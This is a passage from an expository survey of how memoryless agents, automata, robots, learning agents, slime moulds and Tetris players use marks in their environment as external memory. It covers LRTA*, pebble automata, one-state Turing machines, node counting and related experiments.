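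LRTA* may take many moves to reach the target. According to Koenig's *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, LRTA* with initial estimates of zero needs at most as many moves as the sum of the distances from all states to the target. With n states, this sum is at most n(n − 1)/2, or 56,616 for 337 squares. Koenig also gives a grid of ten squares in which the target is four moves from the start and LRTA* can take 18 moves to reach it. Depth-first search follows each branch to its end and then backs out, so its number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of states. It takes at most 672 moves in the largest maze, but it has to remember which branches it has tried.

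LRTA* improves when the agent repeats the task. After the run in the table, the stored estimates are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are the exact path distances. A second mouse that started with these estimates would go directly to the cheese from any square. Korf proves that over repeated attempts the estimates converge to the exact distances along every shortest route, if the initial estimates are never too high, the starting points vary at random and the agent breaks ties at random. After that, the agent can stop updating the estimates and follow them as a memoryless policy, with path distance as its progress measure. The maze network cannot use such a table, because each episode can bring a new maze and the network's weights do not change during an episode.

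### Agent-centred search

LRTA* belongs to a family of methods that Koenig calls agent-centred search. These methods search a small part of the environment around the agent's current state, choose one or a few moves, carry them out, and search again from the new state. They differ in how far they look ahead and in what they store. The form of LRTA* above looks one move ahead. By contrast, an agent that knows the whole environment can search all of it before moving and then follow a shortest path.

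Between these extremes, looking further ahead shortens the walk. Korf tested RTA*, a close relative of LRTA* that stores the second-best sum instead of the best, on sliding-tile puzzles. With 8 tiles, searching 10 moves ahead meant simulating about 92 positions per move, and solutions averaged 42 moves against an optimum of 21. With 15 tiles, solutions were also twice the optimal length, 106 moves against 53, but this required searching 22 moves ahead and simulating about 2,600 positions per move. With 24 tiles, searching 25 moves ahead gave solutions of about 400 moves, against an optimum that Korf estimated at about 100.

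Thomas and Ruml (2025) explain in *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search* how newer versions combine a longer lookahead with stored estimates. In their example, the agent examines ten squares before it moves, then updates all ten estimates at once. The initial estimates ignore obstacles and put one square 1.4 from the target. The update raises this estimate to 7.4 because the square is in a pocket whose exit leads back past the start, so the agent detects the local minimum without walking into it.

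Looking further ahead does not remove every detour when an agent has to discover the map as it goes. Koenig analysed an agent that always takes a shortest path to the nearest state it has not yet visited. He constructed environments in which the number of moves it makes grows slightly faster than the number of states, whereas depth-first search needs moves only in proportion to the number of states.

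Agents that do not know where they are can use the same approach. Koenig and Simmons gave their robot a map of the maze but not its starting square or orientation. The search then runs over sets of places where the robot could be, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of places. Their version, Min-Max LRTA*, chooses each move by assuming the worst possible observation will follow. It plans only near the current set, and each observation rules out some places, so the robot never has to plan for most of the possibilities.

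All these versions of LRTA* need memory for their estimates. Koenig says the amount is proportional to the number of states and actions the agent has seen. In the largest maze, storing a distance between 0 and 336 for each of the 337 squares takes up to about 2,800 bits, while the mouse's position can hold 8.4 bits. The agent can store this table internally or, as some trail-laying robots do, write the numbers on the squares, where a memoryless policy can read them.

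## How much computing power marks in the environment add

Computer scientists have proved what agents gain by marking their environment, both for devices that carry one or two pebbles through a maze and for machines that rewrite every cell they visit. The results depend on details such as whether the agent sees neighboring marks or only the one it stands on.

### Pebbles in a maze

A finite automaton is a device with a fixed, finite number of internal states. At each step, its input and current state determine what it does and which state it enters next. A deterministic memoryless policy is an automaton with only one state. In the classic maze problem, the automaton stands on a grid square, knows which way is north and detects only which neighbouring squares are open. It has to visit every square of the maze, which can be any finite size and can contain loops.

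*One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths* (Hoffmann, 1981) credits Budach with proving in 1975 that every finite automaton, however many states it has, fails to search some plane maze. For any single finite maze, there is still an automaton that can explore it, as *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (Bhagat and Pelc, 2023) points out, because a large enough automaton can have the route built in.

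Kilibarda (2017), in *On Reduction of Automata in Labyrinths*, shows why extra states help so little. For a given automaton, he constructs two pieces of maze, one to replace every east–west corridor and one to replace every north–south corridor. With these pieces inserted into any plane maze that has no dead ends, the automaton always takes the first left at the original junctions, always takes the first right, or does not move at all. An automaton that always turns left circles one block of walls forever and misses every junction that is not on its circuit. Following the wall works in loop-free mazes because they have no free-standing blocks.

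The result changes if the automaton has pebbles, which it can drop on its square, detect when it comes back and pick up again. Blum and Kozen showed in 1978 that two pebbles are enough to search every plane maze, and Hoffmann proved that one pebble is not enough.

LaValle's *Algorithms for maze searching* explains Blum and Kozen's method. The robot follows walls, and it has to combine the separate blocks of wall into one tour. On each block it finds the westernmost of the southernmost corners and treats the line running south from there to the next real wall as a wall too. It follows these imaginary walls and never crosses them, so a single closed walk takes it past every block. It makes zigzag detours to cover the open space in between.

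To recognise the special corner, the robot needs two numbers. The first is the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, which is 4 after a clockwise loop that does not cross itself and −4 after an anticlockwise one. The robot only needs to store the remainder after dividing this number by 3, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so three internal states are enough. The second number is the latitude, the steps north minus the steps south, which the robot uses to check whether any part of the block lies further south than the corner. Latitude can grow with the size of the maze, so no fixed number of states can store it.

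The automaton can store its latitude as the distance between two pebbles, measured along the wall. Suppose the latitude is 5. The first pebble marks how far the automaton has got along the wall, and the second lies five squares further on. The automaton takes its next step along the wall and brings the first pebble with it, which shortens the gap to 4. If the step led north, the latitude is now 6, so the automaton walks ahead and moves the second pebble two squares further. If the step led east or west, the latitude is still 5, so it moves the second pebble one square. If the step led south, the latitude is 4 and the second pebble is already in the right place.

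While it walks from one pebble to the other, the automaton has to remember only which of these cases applies and on which side of each pebble the wall was, and a few states are enough for both. It needs to remember the side because a walk along a narrow corridor passes the same square twice. When the gap is zero and the next step leads south, the automaton has found a part of the block that lies lower than the corner where it started counting.

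A single pebble can mark a place, but its distance can only be measured from the automaton, which has to keep moving. Hoffmann's proof rules out any cleverer use of one pebble.

Existing walls can replace some pebbles. Bhagat and Pelc studied infinite wedges of the grid, each lying between two lines that start from the same point. An automaton needs no pebbles to sweep a connected wedge narrower than 180 degrees if walls block both sides. It moves west along each row until a wall stops it, then east until a wall stops it, and then goes to the next row. Each open side raises the number of pebbles needed by one. Wedges of 180 degrees or more need one more pebble than narrower wedges with the same number of open sides.

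These methods rely on the compass. In a general graph, a set of points joined by connections, the connections at each point are numbered arbitrarily instead of labelled with directions. *Label-Guided Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*, by Cohen, Fraigniaud and colleagues, reports Rollik's proof that no automaton with a finite number of pebbles can explore every graph, even among graphs that can be drawn in the plane without crossings and have three connections at every point.

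The maze network only partly resembles these automata, which sense only their own square and its openings but have several internal states. The network sees the whole maze and has no internal state. Its mazes also never exceed 25×25 squares, while the theorems concern mazes of every size. Budach's theorem therefore does not limit the maze network. Blum and Kozen's result is more relevant because it shows that very little writing can be enough. In the largest Procgen maze, the positions of two pebbles can store at most 2 × 8.4 = 16.8 bits, compared with about 2,800 for a full table of distances.

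### A machine with one internal state

A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. The symbol and the machine's internal state determine what it does, so if the machine has only one state, its behavior depends on the symbol alone. A one-state machine is the closest formal counterpart of a memoryless agent that can write to its environment, although it sees less than most agents do, because it reads only the cell it is on.

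One state is enough for counting. De Biasi (2018), in *The Power of One-State Turing Machines*, describes a machine that compares two numbers. The input consists of a row of u's, then a row of zeros, then the letter h. The machine follows these rules:

| Reads | Writes | Moves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | U | right | prepare the row of tally marks |
| 0 | 1 | left | add one to the binary number |
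| 1 | Z | right | carry to the next digit |
| Z | 0 | left | complete the carry on the way back |
| U | C | right | count off one tally mark |
| C | B | left | pass over a counted mark |
| B | C | right | restore it on the way back |
| blank | blank | left | run left for ever |
| h | | | halt |

On the input uuu00h, the head first crosses the u's. It then goes back and forth, each time adding one to the binary number on the right and counting off one tally mark on the left. The tape is shown below each time the head reaches the first binary digit from the left. The lowest digit comes first, so 10 stands for one and 01 for two.

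```
after  3 moves:  U U U 0 0 h
after  5 moves:  U U C 1 0 h
after 11 moves:  U C C 0 1 h
after 17 moves:  C C C 1 1 h
```

On the next pass both digits are 1, so the carry passes through both to the h, and the machine halts after 19 moves. If the input has only two u's, the head runs out of tally marks, reaches the blank tape on the left and never returns. In general, the machine halts on n u's and m zeros if and only if n is at least 2^m − 1.

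The machine can do this because the symbols record which way the head last crossed a cell. Both B and C stand for a counted mark. The head writes B when it crosses a cell moving left and C when it crosses moving right, and when it next reaches either symbol, it moves in the opposite direction. A machine with more states could store its direction of travel internally.

De Biasi treats an input as accepted if the machine halts on it. The inputs that this machine accepts do not form a context-free language, so no machine with finitely many states and a stack (a store in which only the top item is accessible) can recognise exactly those inputs. De Biasi also proves that no one-state machine can accept the string "1" and reject everything else, because a one-state machine that halts on "1" also halts on "11", "111" and so on. A finite automaton can accept only "1" with a handful of states and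 no writing. One-state machines and finite automata can therefore each recognise some sets of inputs that the other cannot.

In 1956 Claude Shannon showed that a two-state Turing machine can be universal, meaning that it can simulate any other Turing machine, and argued that a one-state machine cannot. Nozaki (1969), in *On the Notion of Universality of Turing Machine*, found a hidden assumption in the one-state argument. Shannon required a machine computing an irrational number to write the digits on its tape in order. One-state machines can't do this because they can't write a sequence that never becomes periodic. But a universal machine could present its results in a less direct form, as Turing and Minsky had allowed.

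The question becomes trivial if there are no restrictions on the form of the results. Nozaki describes a one-state machine whose head only moves right. It counts as universal if the person reading the tape may use any computable procedure to interpret it, because that person can then do all the computing, working out the simulated machine's state from the input and the number of steps.

Nozaki's own proof requires only that the simulating machine stops exactly when the simulated one stops. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt, so none can determine it for a universal machine, but one does exist for one-state machines. In a one-state machine, every cell that starts blank goes through the same sequence of symbols, visit by visit, and sends the head in the same sequence of directions. The number of symbols is finite, so this sequence eventually repeats. A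 finite calculation then shows how often a head that enters blank tape will come back, and whether it will stop there. One-state machines are therefore not universal under this definition.

A small change to the head removes the limit. In *Unconventional “Stateless” Turing–Like Machines*, Arulanandham (2007) lets the head of a one-state machine read and write three neighbouring cells at once, while still moving one cell at a time. This machine can compute anything a Turing machine can. Two of the three cells stay under the head after each move, so the machine can write a note in one of them and read it at the next step. An ordinary one-state machine writes only in the cell it is about to leave, so it carries no information to the next cell. A second internal state also makes universality possible, so carrying a single bit from step to step is enough, whether the machine stores it in its internal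 state or on the tape.

### Robots that avoid their own trails

Some robots leave a trail on the ground and steer away from it. Koenig's *Open Problem* models this behaviour with a rule called node counting. Each square has a number, initially zero, that represents the amount of trail on it. At each step, the robot adds 1 to the number on its own square and moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. It has no internal memory or map, and needs to read only the squares next to it.

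In the small maze below, the robot starts on square 1, the target is square 7, and squares 4 and 5 are a dead end.

```
# # 5 # #
# # 4 # #
1 2 3 6 7
```

Two ties come up in this run, at moves 3 and 6, and the robot breaks both in the unhelpful direction.

| Move | Robot on | Marks on neighbours | New mark | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | square 2: 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | square 1: 1, square 3: 0 | 1 | 3 |
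| 3 | 3 | square 2: 1, square 4: 0, square 6: 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | square 3: 1, square 5: 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | square 4: 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | square 3: 1, square 5: 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | square 4: 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | square 3: 1, square 5: 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | square 2: 1, square 4: 3, square 6: 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | square 3: 2, square 7: 0 | 1 | 7 |

The robot arrives after 10 moves, while the shortest route takes 4. At move 9, it can tell from the marks, but not from its position alone, that it has visited square 4 and not yet square 6.

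If the robot enters an unmarked dead-end corridor of L squares on its first visit to a junction, it returns to the junction after 2L or 2L + 2 moves, depending on how it breaks the tie next to the far end. For six squares, that is at most 14 moves. The memoryless mouse that moves inward with probability 0.9 needs 149,460 moves on average to get out of such a corridor. The robot takes longer if it has visited the junction often before it enters the corridor, because the high mark on the junction can send it back into the dead end several times.

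Node counting does not use the target's location. The robot finds the target because it eventually visits every square, provided that it can reach every square from every other. It then keeps revisiting all of them.

Koenig reports that the time node counting takes to visit every square can grow exponentially with the number of squares in the worst case. The known examples with two-way moves are trees in which some junctions have more and more branches as the tree grows. In a grid, no square has more than four neighbours, and in experiments on grids the covering times grew almost exactly like those of methods with a proven polynomial limit, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of squares. When Koenig wrote, it was not known whether node counting also has a polynomial limit on grids.

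Learning Real-Time A* has such a limit. If its estimates start at zero, it differs from node counting only in that it writes 1 more than the lowest neighbouring number instead of 1 more than the square's own number. Koenig notes that this is harder to build into a real robot. A robot can add trail to a square without measuring how much is already there, but it has to know the current level to set the square to a calculated one.

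### Fixed marks and rewritable marks

The numbers in node counting keep growing, but a few symbols per point are enough for a memoryless agent that can see the marks on neighbouring points. *Zero-Memory Graph Exploration with Unknown Inports* (Böckenhauer, Frei and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that can colour the point it stands on and see the colours of neighbouring points, but does not know which way it came. It must visit every point of an unknown graph, return to its starting point and stop there.

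For trees, which include loop-free mazes, Böckenhauer and colleagues give a simple rule. On a blank square, the agent writes the number that follows the previous square's number in the cycle 1, 2, 3. It then moves to any blank neighbour or, if there is none, back to the neighbour with the preceding number in the cycle. The starting square is the only square marked 1 that has no neighbour marked 3, so the agent can recognise it and stop. The rule needs three numbers because, with only two, the squares before and after the current one would look the same.

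In the maze above, this agent marks squares 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, walks back to square 3, and reaches square 7 after 8 moves. It walks along each connection twice, so its whole tour of the largest Procgen maze takes no more moves than depth-first search with internal memory. That tour would still exceed Maze's step limit. Each square is blank or holds one of three numbers, so it needs 2 bits, and the whole maze needs 674. Like Learning Real-Time A*, the rule is local enough for a very shallow network to compute.

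The agent in this example never changes a mark once it has written it. Böckenhauer and colleagues proved that on graphs with loops, an agent that can colour each point only once needs as many colours as there are points, counting the blank as a colour. The number depends mainly on the length of the longest loop. If the agent can change its marks, eight colours are enough for every graph.

Takahashi, Kanaya and colleagues (2025), in *Recolorable Graph Exploration by an Oblivious Agent with Fewer Colors*, reduced this number to six. Their agent uses a form of depth-first search that extends the path back to the start only to points that are not next to any earlier part of it, so the agent always has exactly one marked neighbour to go back to. It recolours points when it has finished with them and while it tests possible extensions.

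Hiraoka, Imori and colleagues (2026), in *Color Complexity of Recolorable Graph Exploration*, proved that graphs in general need at least four colours, so the smallest sufficient number is four, five or six. Trees need only three colours if the agent can rewrite the colours, but two are too few even for three points in a row.

What the agent can see also matters. Cohen and colleagues studied memoryless robots that see only the label of the point they are on and know which connection they came in by. These robots need more labels as the number of connections at a point grows, so no fixed number is enough for all graphs. Takahashi and colleagues need only six colours however many connections there are. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the agent sees, because Cohen and colleagues' labels were also fixed in advance. Their lower bound doesn't apply to mazes, where no square has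 more than four neighbours.

Real trails fade, and a patch of ground can hold only so much of them. Koenig suggests modelling this with a limit k, so that a square with mark u gains another unit with probability (k − u)/k. Once every square in an area has reached k, the marks no longer distinguish the squares. A robot that breaks ties by a fixed rule can then repeat a state and circle for ever, as an agent without marks can.

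If someone wipes a square clean under node counting, the robot returns there sooner than necessary and loses some time. Koenig describes robots that kept covering the ground when people moved them or destroyed parts of the trail. The rule with three numbers is more fragile. Suppose the agent in the small maze must visit every square and return, and someone wipes square 2 while it is at the far end. When the agent gets back to square 2, the neighbouring marks are 1 and 3. It follows the rule and writes the number after the higher one, which is 1 again. It then turns round to look for a 3, goes back to square 3, looks for a 2 there and finds none.

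## Agents and organisms that store information in their surroundings

People designed the rules that the trail-laying robots and graph-exploring agents follow. A learning agent has to find such a rule by trial and error, and its reward often shows only whether a whole attempt went well, not which mark helped.

### One bit for a cart

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave a memoryless learner a single bit that it could read and change. They call this stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for activity whose results stimulate further activity.

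In their main task, a cart moves along a row of five places. It starts at the unloading place at one end, has to fetch a load from the other end, and earns a reward when it brings the load back. Between the two ends, the cart should go right when empty and left when loaded, but it cannot see whether it is loaded. A deterministic memoryless policy must choose one direction for both cases, so the cart either never reaches the load or never returns with it.

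With the extra bit, and two extra actions that set it to 1 or clear it to 0, the following rule solves the task:

| Cart's place | Bit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading place | 0 | set the bit |
| Unloading place or in between | 1 | go right |
| Loading place | 1 | clear the bit |
| Loading place or in between | 0 | go left |

If the bit starts at 1, the cart needs four moves out, one step to clear the bit and four moves back. These nine steps match the optimum the paper reports.

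The policy was a table with one number for each combination of observation and action, not a neural network. Peshkin and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting the numbers. SARSA(1) moves the number for every action in an attempt towards the reward that followed it. VAPS(1) adjusts each action's number according to how much more often the cart took that action than its probabilities predicted, so a surprising result changes the numbers for unlikely actions the most. Each method had 50 runs of 1,000 attempts, and both did equally well. Most runs settled on nine steps, but a few reached nine and did not stay there.

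The experimenters then added a second loading place, where picking up a load led to a punishment, so a single wrong turn now ruined the attempt. One bit was still enough to represent a solution. SARSA(1) penalized all the actions in a failed attempt, including the correct ones, and did not reliably learn the task. VAPS(1) put more of the penalty on the wrong turn and consistently came close to the best policy.

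### Why a freely writable bit is hard to learn

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, this approach worked in small problems but did not scale to harder ones. They show why with a task in which an agent must reach a cookie on a grid while an invisible force pulls it down. The force turns 90 percent of upward moves into downward ones until the agent presses a button. One bit can record whether the agent has pressed the button, but two standard learning methods could not consistently solve the task using that bit.

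Learning can be unstable because the agent can write things that are not true. If it writes "force off" before pressing the button, its next observation looks like one from which the cookie is easy to reach. The agent therefore overestimates the value of its position. Another problem is that letting the agent write k bits while it moves multiplies the number of actions by 2^k.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore restricted what the agent can write. Their memory is a list of k past observations, and at each step the agent decides only whether to add the current observation and drop the oldest. The agent can forget an event, but it can't record one that never happened. A variant stores the action along with the observation.

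An accurate memory can still mislead a learner. In another of their tasks, every observation is the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Suppose its memory holds only the last action it stored. After actions 1 and 2, the memory contains a 2, and action 3 then earns the reward. But the memory also contains a 2 if the agent starts with action 2, and action 3 then earns nothing.

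Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the highest estimate at the next step. Because a stored 2 can lead to a reward one step later, Q-learning values "start with action 2" at γ, the discount factor. It values the correct start at only γ², because that reward comes two steps later. Q-learning therefore keeps switching between the correct policy and a worthless one.

The remedy is to judge an action by what happens many steps later. In the task with the invisible force, the same method did far better when it looked 20 steps ahead than when it looked 5 steps ahead. A longer list also helped, because fewer different histories then led to the same memory contents.

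On harder benchmarks, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each combination of task and memory 30 times with the learning method PPO. In corridor tasks, agents with lists of six observations succeeded, while agents with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did no better than random. In two grid tasks with a view of 3×3 squares, agents with lists of three observations learned reliably, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. On graphics processors, training with a list of observations was 1.7 to 2.9 times as fast as training with an LSTM.

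The agents in these experiments choose what to write, but the designers provide the memory and show each agent all of it at every step, so an agent never has to return to a mark to read it.

Training is also difficult for language-model agents that keep notes between sessions. *Memory-R2* (2026) points out that these notes make an agent's past actions part of its future environment. Some training methods run several attempts at the same task and reward the better ones. If the notes differ between attempts, the attempts start the next session from different states, so comparing them is unfair.

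### Keeping time by moving the eyes

An agent can also store information in a place that nobody provided for that purpose. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a length of time. The agent looks at a screen and can only move its gaze, in small steps. Once it has looked at a cross in the centre, a target appears. Then a "Ready" signal flashes, followed by a "Set" signal 10 to 100 frames (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds) later. The agent has to let the same amount of time pass after "Set" before it looks at the target, and it earns a reward if its timing is close enough.

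Nothing on the screen changes between the two flashes. If the agent kept its gaze still, a feedforward network would receive the same image after 20 frames as after 80, so it could not distinguish the two moments.

Deverett and colleagues compared two agents in 15 training runs each. Both processed the image with the same arrangement of convolutional blocks as the maze network, followed by a 128-unit LSTM in one agent and a feedforward layer of the same size in the other. The LSTM agent was almost perfect, including on intervals absent from its training. Its internal activity rose steadily after "Ready" and fell after "Set", returning to its starting level when the right amount of time had passed. Its gaze stayed near the centre until it was time to move to the target.

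The feedforward agent also learned the task, though more slowly. Its intervals varied more, it overestimated the shortest and underestimated the longest, and it did worse on new intervals.

The agent kept time with its gaze. After "Ready", its gaze moved along much the same path in every trial, so the gaze position showed how much time had passed. At "Set", the gaze left this path and followed another to the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had travelled before it turned off, and the longer it then took to reach the target.

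The gaze also has to store that "Set" has occurred, because the signal is visible only briefly. The flash sends the gaze off the first path, and from there the network continues towards the target. The agent has to move its gaze to keep time because only its gaze can differ from frame to frame.

The evidence that Deverett and colleagues' agent stores time in its gaze comes from the recorded gaze paths and from the design of the task, which leaves the agent nowhere else to store it. Déletang and colleagues pushed their corridor agent off its path during a trial, but Deverett and colleagues did not do the same with the gaze.

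The spread of the agent's intervals grew roughly as the interval length to the power of 0.7. Small independent errors at each step along the path would give a power of 0.5, and errors that grew in proportion to the interval would give a power of 1, so independent errors at each step do not fully explain the result.

The feedforward agent could do the task without internal memory, but it had to learn from long stretches of experience. When Deverett and colleagues calculated the learning updates from 10 steps at a time instead of 100, its performance collapsed, while the LSTM agent still learned. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the invisible force, and Peshkin and colleagues got their best results with methods that used the reward for the whole attempt. A useful mark often helps many steps after the agent makes it, so a method that considers only the next few steps may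 miss its value.

Rats may use a similar strategy. Deverett and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that had to wait for a set time developed fixed sequences of movements that filled the interval.

### Artifacts and the length of a history

Martin and colleagues asked more generally when an observation can serve as memory. They call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if the agent can see o only after it has seen o′. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. Whenever she sees the folded page, she knows that she has seen it unfolded before.

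The definition covers more than deliberate marks, because a mouse's position can be an artifact even if the mouse leaves nothing behind. If a mouse always starts on the same square of the same loop-free maze, an image of it on a distant square is an artifact of the images of it on every square along the way, because the mouse can't have reached that square by any other route.

Their main theorem shows that artifacts shorten the history an agent needs. Let H be a history with more than one observation, including an artifact and the observation it guarantees. Let H′ be the same history without the guaranteed observation, which we can call X. The theorem states that H′ predicts the next observation, Y, as well as H does. The proof uses mutual information, written I(Y; H), which measures how many bits H reveals about Y. The chain rule for mutual information gives

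I(Y; H) = I(Y; H′) + I(Y; X | H′).

The last term is the information that X adds to H′, which is zero because the artifact in H′ determines X. A history with k artifacts can lose k observations in this way if each artifact guarantees a different one.

This proof requires the artifact to show when the earlier observation occurred, not only that it occurred. But a crumb can show that the mouse has been on a square without showing when. In a talk in May 2026, Martin and colleagues presented a revised definition that adds a condition on the steps between the two observations.

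### What a visible path is worth

The theorem concerns the length of a history, while the experiments measure capacity, which Martin and colleagues define as the number of learnable weights in the agent. They say that an agent has externalised memory if, in an environment with the artifacts, it does as well as a larger agent of the same design does without them.

The test used a 13×13 grid. Each square has its own pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent sees the square it is on and the eight around it as an image of 24×24 pixels. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start, so the total reward is the number of times it gets there. The simpler of the two agent designs calculates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, with 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. The other is a network with two or three layers and between 4 and 32 units per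 layer. Each setting had 30 runs.

In the first experiment, the experimenters drew the shortest path to the goal on the floor. In the second, they drew a path eight steps longer than necessary, a path that turned away from the goal, a random path, or a set of geometric shapes as landmarks. The third used the agent's own fading path. The table shows the average total reward of the simpler design.

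| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that turns away | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
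| Own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path made the largest difference. With it, an agent with 16 weights collected more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. The networks gained less. Those with three layers of 16 units averaged 4,313 points with the path and 3,658 without it.

Part of the difference between the two designs may come from what the agents could see. In the simpler design, a smaller agent also had a smaller view. With 16 weights it saw only the central 4×4 pixels of its own square, and with 64 it saw only that square. The networks always received the whole image. In the simpler design, a drawn path therefore helped agents that had both few weights and a small view.

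The task requires almost no memory within an episode. The goal does not move and the patterns distinguish the squares, so an agent with the full view can choose its best move from what it currently sees. Its weights store what it has learned over many episodes about which move to make where. In their talk, Martin and colleagues say, "When we say memory, we mean capacity." The feedforward agent that timed intervals, by contrast, had to use its environment to carry information from one step to the next.

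The fixed paths also came from the experimenters, who knew where the goal was and drew the route on the floor. An agent that follows this route needs fewer weights because part of the solution is already in the environment. The random path and the landmarks did not show the way to the goal, but they probably helped by making squares easier to tell apart. These experiments show that information in the environment can replace learned weights, but not that an agent can put it there.

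The fading path is a closer test because the agent's own movements create it. At every step, the environment drew 8 pixels between the agent's old square and its new one. With a probability of 0.25, it also cleared 300 random pixels across the whole floor. The floor has 104×104 pixels, so a drawn pixel has a 50% chance of surviving about 100 steps. According to the talk, the visible path gradually came to follow the squares that the agent visited most and approached the shortest route.

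At every size, agents with the fading path earned more on average than agents of the same size without one. Only one pair met the stricter test, in which an agent with a path must match a larger agent without one. The agent with 256 weights and a path earned 7,599, against 6,434 for the agent with 400 weights and no path. That comparison was easier to win because agents without a path did worse with 400 weights than with 256. Neither the 256-weight nor the 400-weight agent with a path earned as much as the 576-weight agent without one, which earned 7,784. Martin and colleagues say in their talk that these results only approximately satisfy their definition. They could not repeat the experiment with networks, because their network design did not learn a good policy when the floor kept changing.

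Martin and colleagues list as an open question whether agents can learn to create helpful artifacts on purpose. Agents in the experiments of Peshkin and of Toro Icarte learned to write on purpose, but into a memory that the designers had built.

### A slime mould that avoids its own trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain or nerves. As it crawls, it leaves behind a layer of transparent slime. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether it uses this slime to recognise where it has been.

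Researchers first let slime moulds choose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with the same food at both ends. When one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 slime moulds chose the clean one. When both arms had slime, they showed no preference but still moved on to the food, much as Koenig's node-counting robots keep going when every square has marks.

The main experiment used a trap familiar from robotics. Sugar spread through a gel from a source behind a U-shaped barrier that the slime mould could not cross. As the slime mould moved towards higher concentrations of sugar, it entered the U and reached a dead end. The trap is a local minimum, like the square in the seven-square maze where a mouse that follows straight-line distance gets stuck.

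Half of the slime moulds started on clean gel, and half on gel that another slime mould had already covered with slime, so their own trails did not stand out. On clean gel, 23 of 24 reached the sugar within 120 hours, but on covered gel only 8 of 24 did. Those on covered gel also stayed in the trap longer and spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored.

Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the barrier and found no sign that the covered gel slowed the organisms down or hid the smell of the sugar. They put 13 slime moulds on clean gel and 16 on covered gel. Only one in each group failed to reach the sugar, and the groups did not differ significantly in speed, distance or time. The covered gel mattered only where the organism had to avoid going back over its own route.

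In this experiment, the slime mould could still leave a trail but could no longer read it. Little else changed, so the result is good evidence that the slime mould uses its trail.

The slime mould does have memory inside its body, however. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, describes how the tubes in its body thicken near food and so record where the food was. The slime mould can also solve mazes without relying on a trail. Reid and colleagues explain that it spreads through the whole maze at once and then withdraws from the parts without food.

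### Rotating a Tetris piece to avoid imagining it

Even people, who have internal memory, use their surroundings to make thinking easier. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied this in Tetris, a video game in which the player rotates and moves falling shapes to fill rows. They call an action pragmatic if it mainly brings the player closer to a physical goal, and epistemic if it mainly improves the player's thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of mental steps, or the chance of error.

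A Tetris player can see how a piece would look after a turn by imagining it or by pressing a key to rotate it. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that a quarter turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds to imagine and as little as 100 to make with a key. The estimate for mental rotation comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. It seems to include the time to recognise both shapes and press a button, so the rotation alone probably took less. Key presses in the game were also about 250 milliseconds apart on average, which is longer than the 100-millisecond minimum. Pressing the key probably still saves time, but less than these estimates suggest.

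Players rotated pieces more than they needed to. An L-shaped piece has four orientations, so placing it should take 1.5 turns on average, but players made more. They made some turns before the whole piece was visible, which revealed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early. They did this more often when the visible part and its column did not identify the shape.

A rarer habit was to move a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, which players did in about 1 percent of drops. Kirsh and Maglio suggest that players did this to count the columns. Experts did it mostly before long drops, when it is harder to judge by eye which column the piece will land in. They dropped these pieces from an average height of about 20 squares, compared with about 16 for ordinary drops.

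Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that as people learn Tetris, they later undo a larger proportion of their moves. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite at higher levels of skill. They recorded 173 games by 59 players, mostly at two tournaments, and counted surplus moves and rotations by five criteria. Under the loosest criteria, these actions became more common up to a modest level of skill, then less common. Under every criterion, the best players rarely used them.

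Destefano and colleagues also point out that a player who moves a piece to one side and then to the other may have changed their mind. Their version of the game showed each piece in full as soon as it appeared, so players had no reason to turn pieces early to identify them. The two groups agree that these actions exist but disagree about how often they occur and whether they are a sign of skill.

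A memoryless policy could use some of these tricks but not others. Moving a piece to the wall and back would not help it, because the piece returns to the same column and the result of the count exists only in the player's head. Rotation can help, because the piece stays rotated. The policy could turn the piece until it fits the gap below and then drop it, checking at each step only whether the current orientation fits.

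## What acting changes about the depth limit on each step

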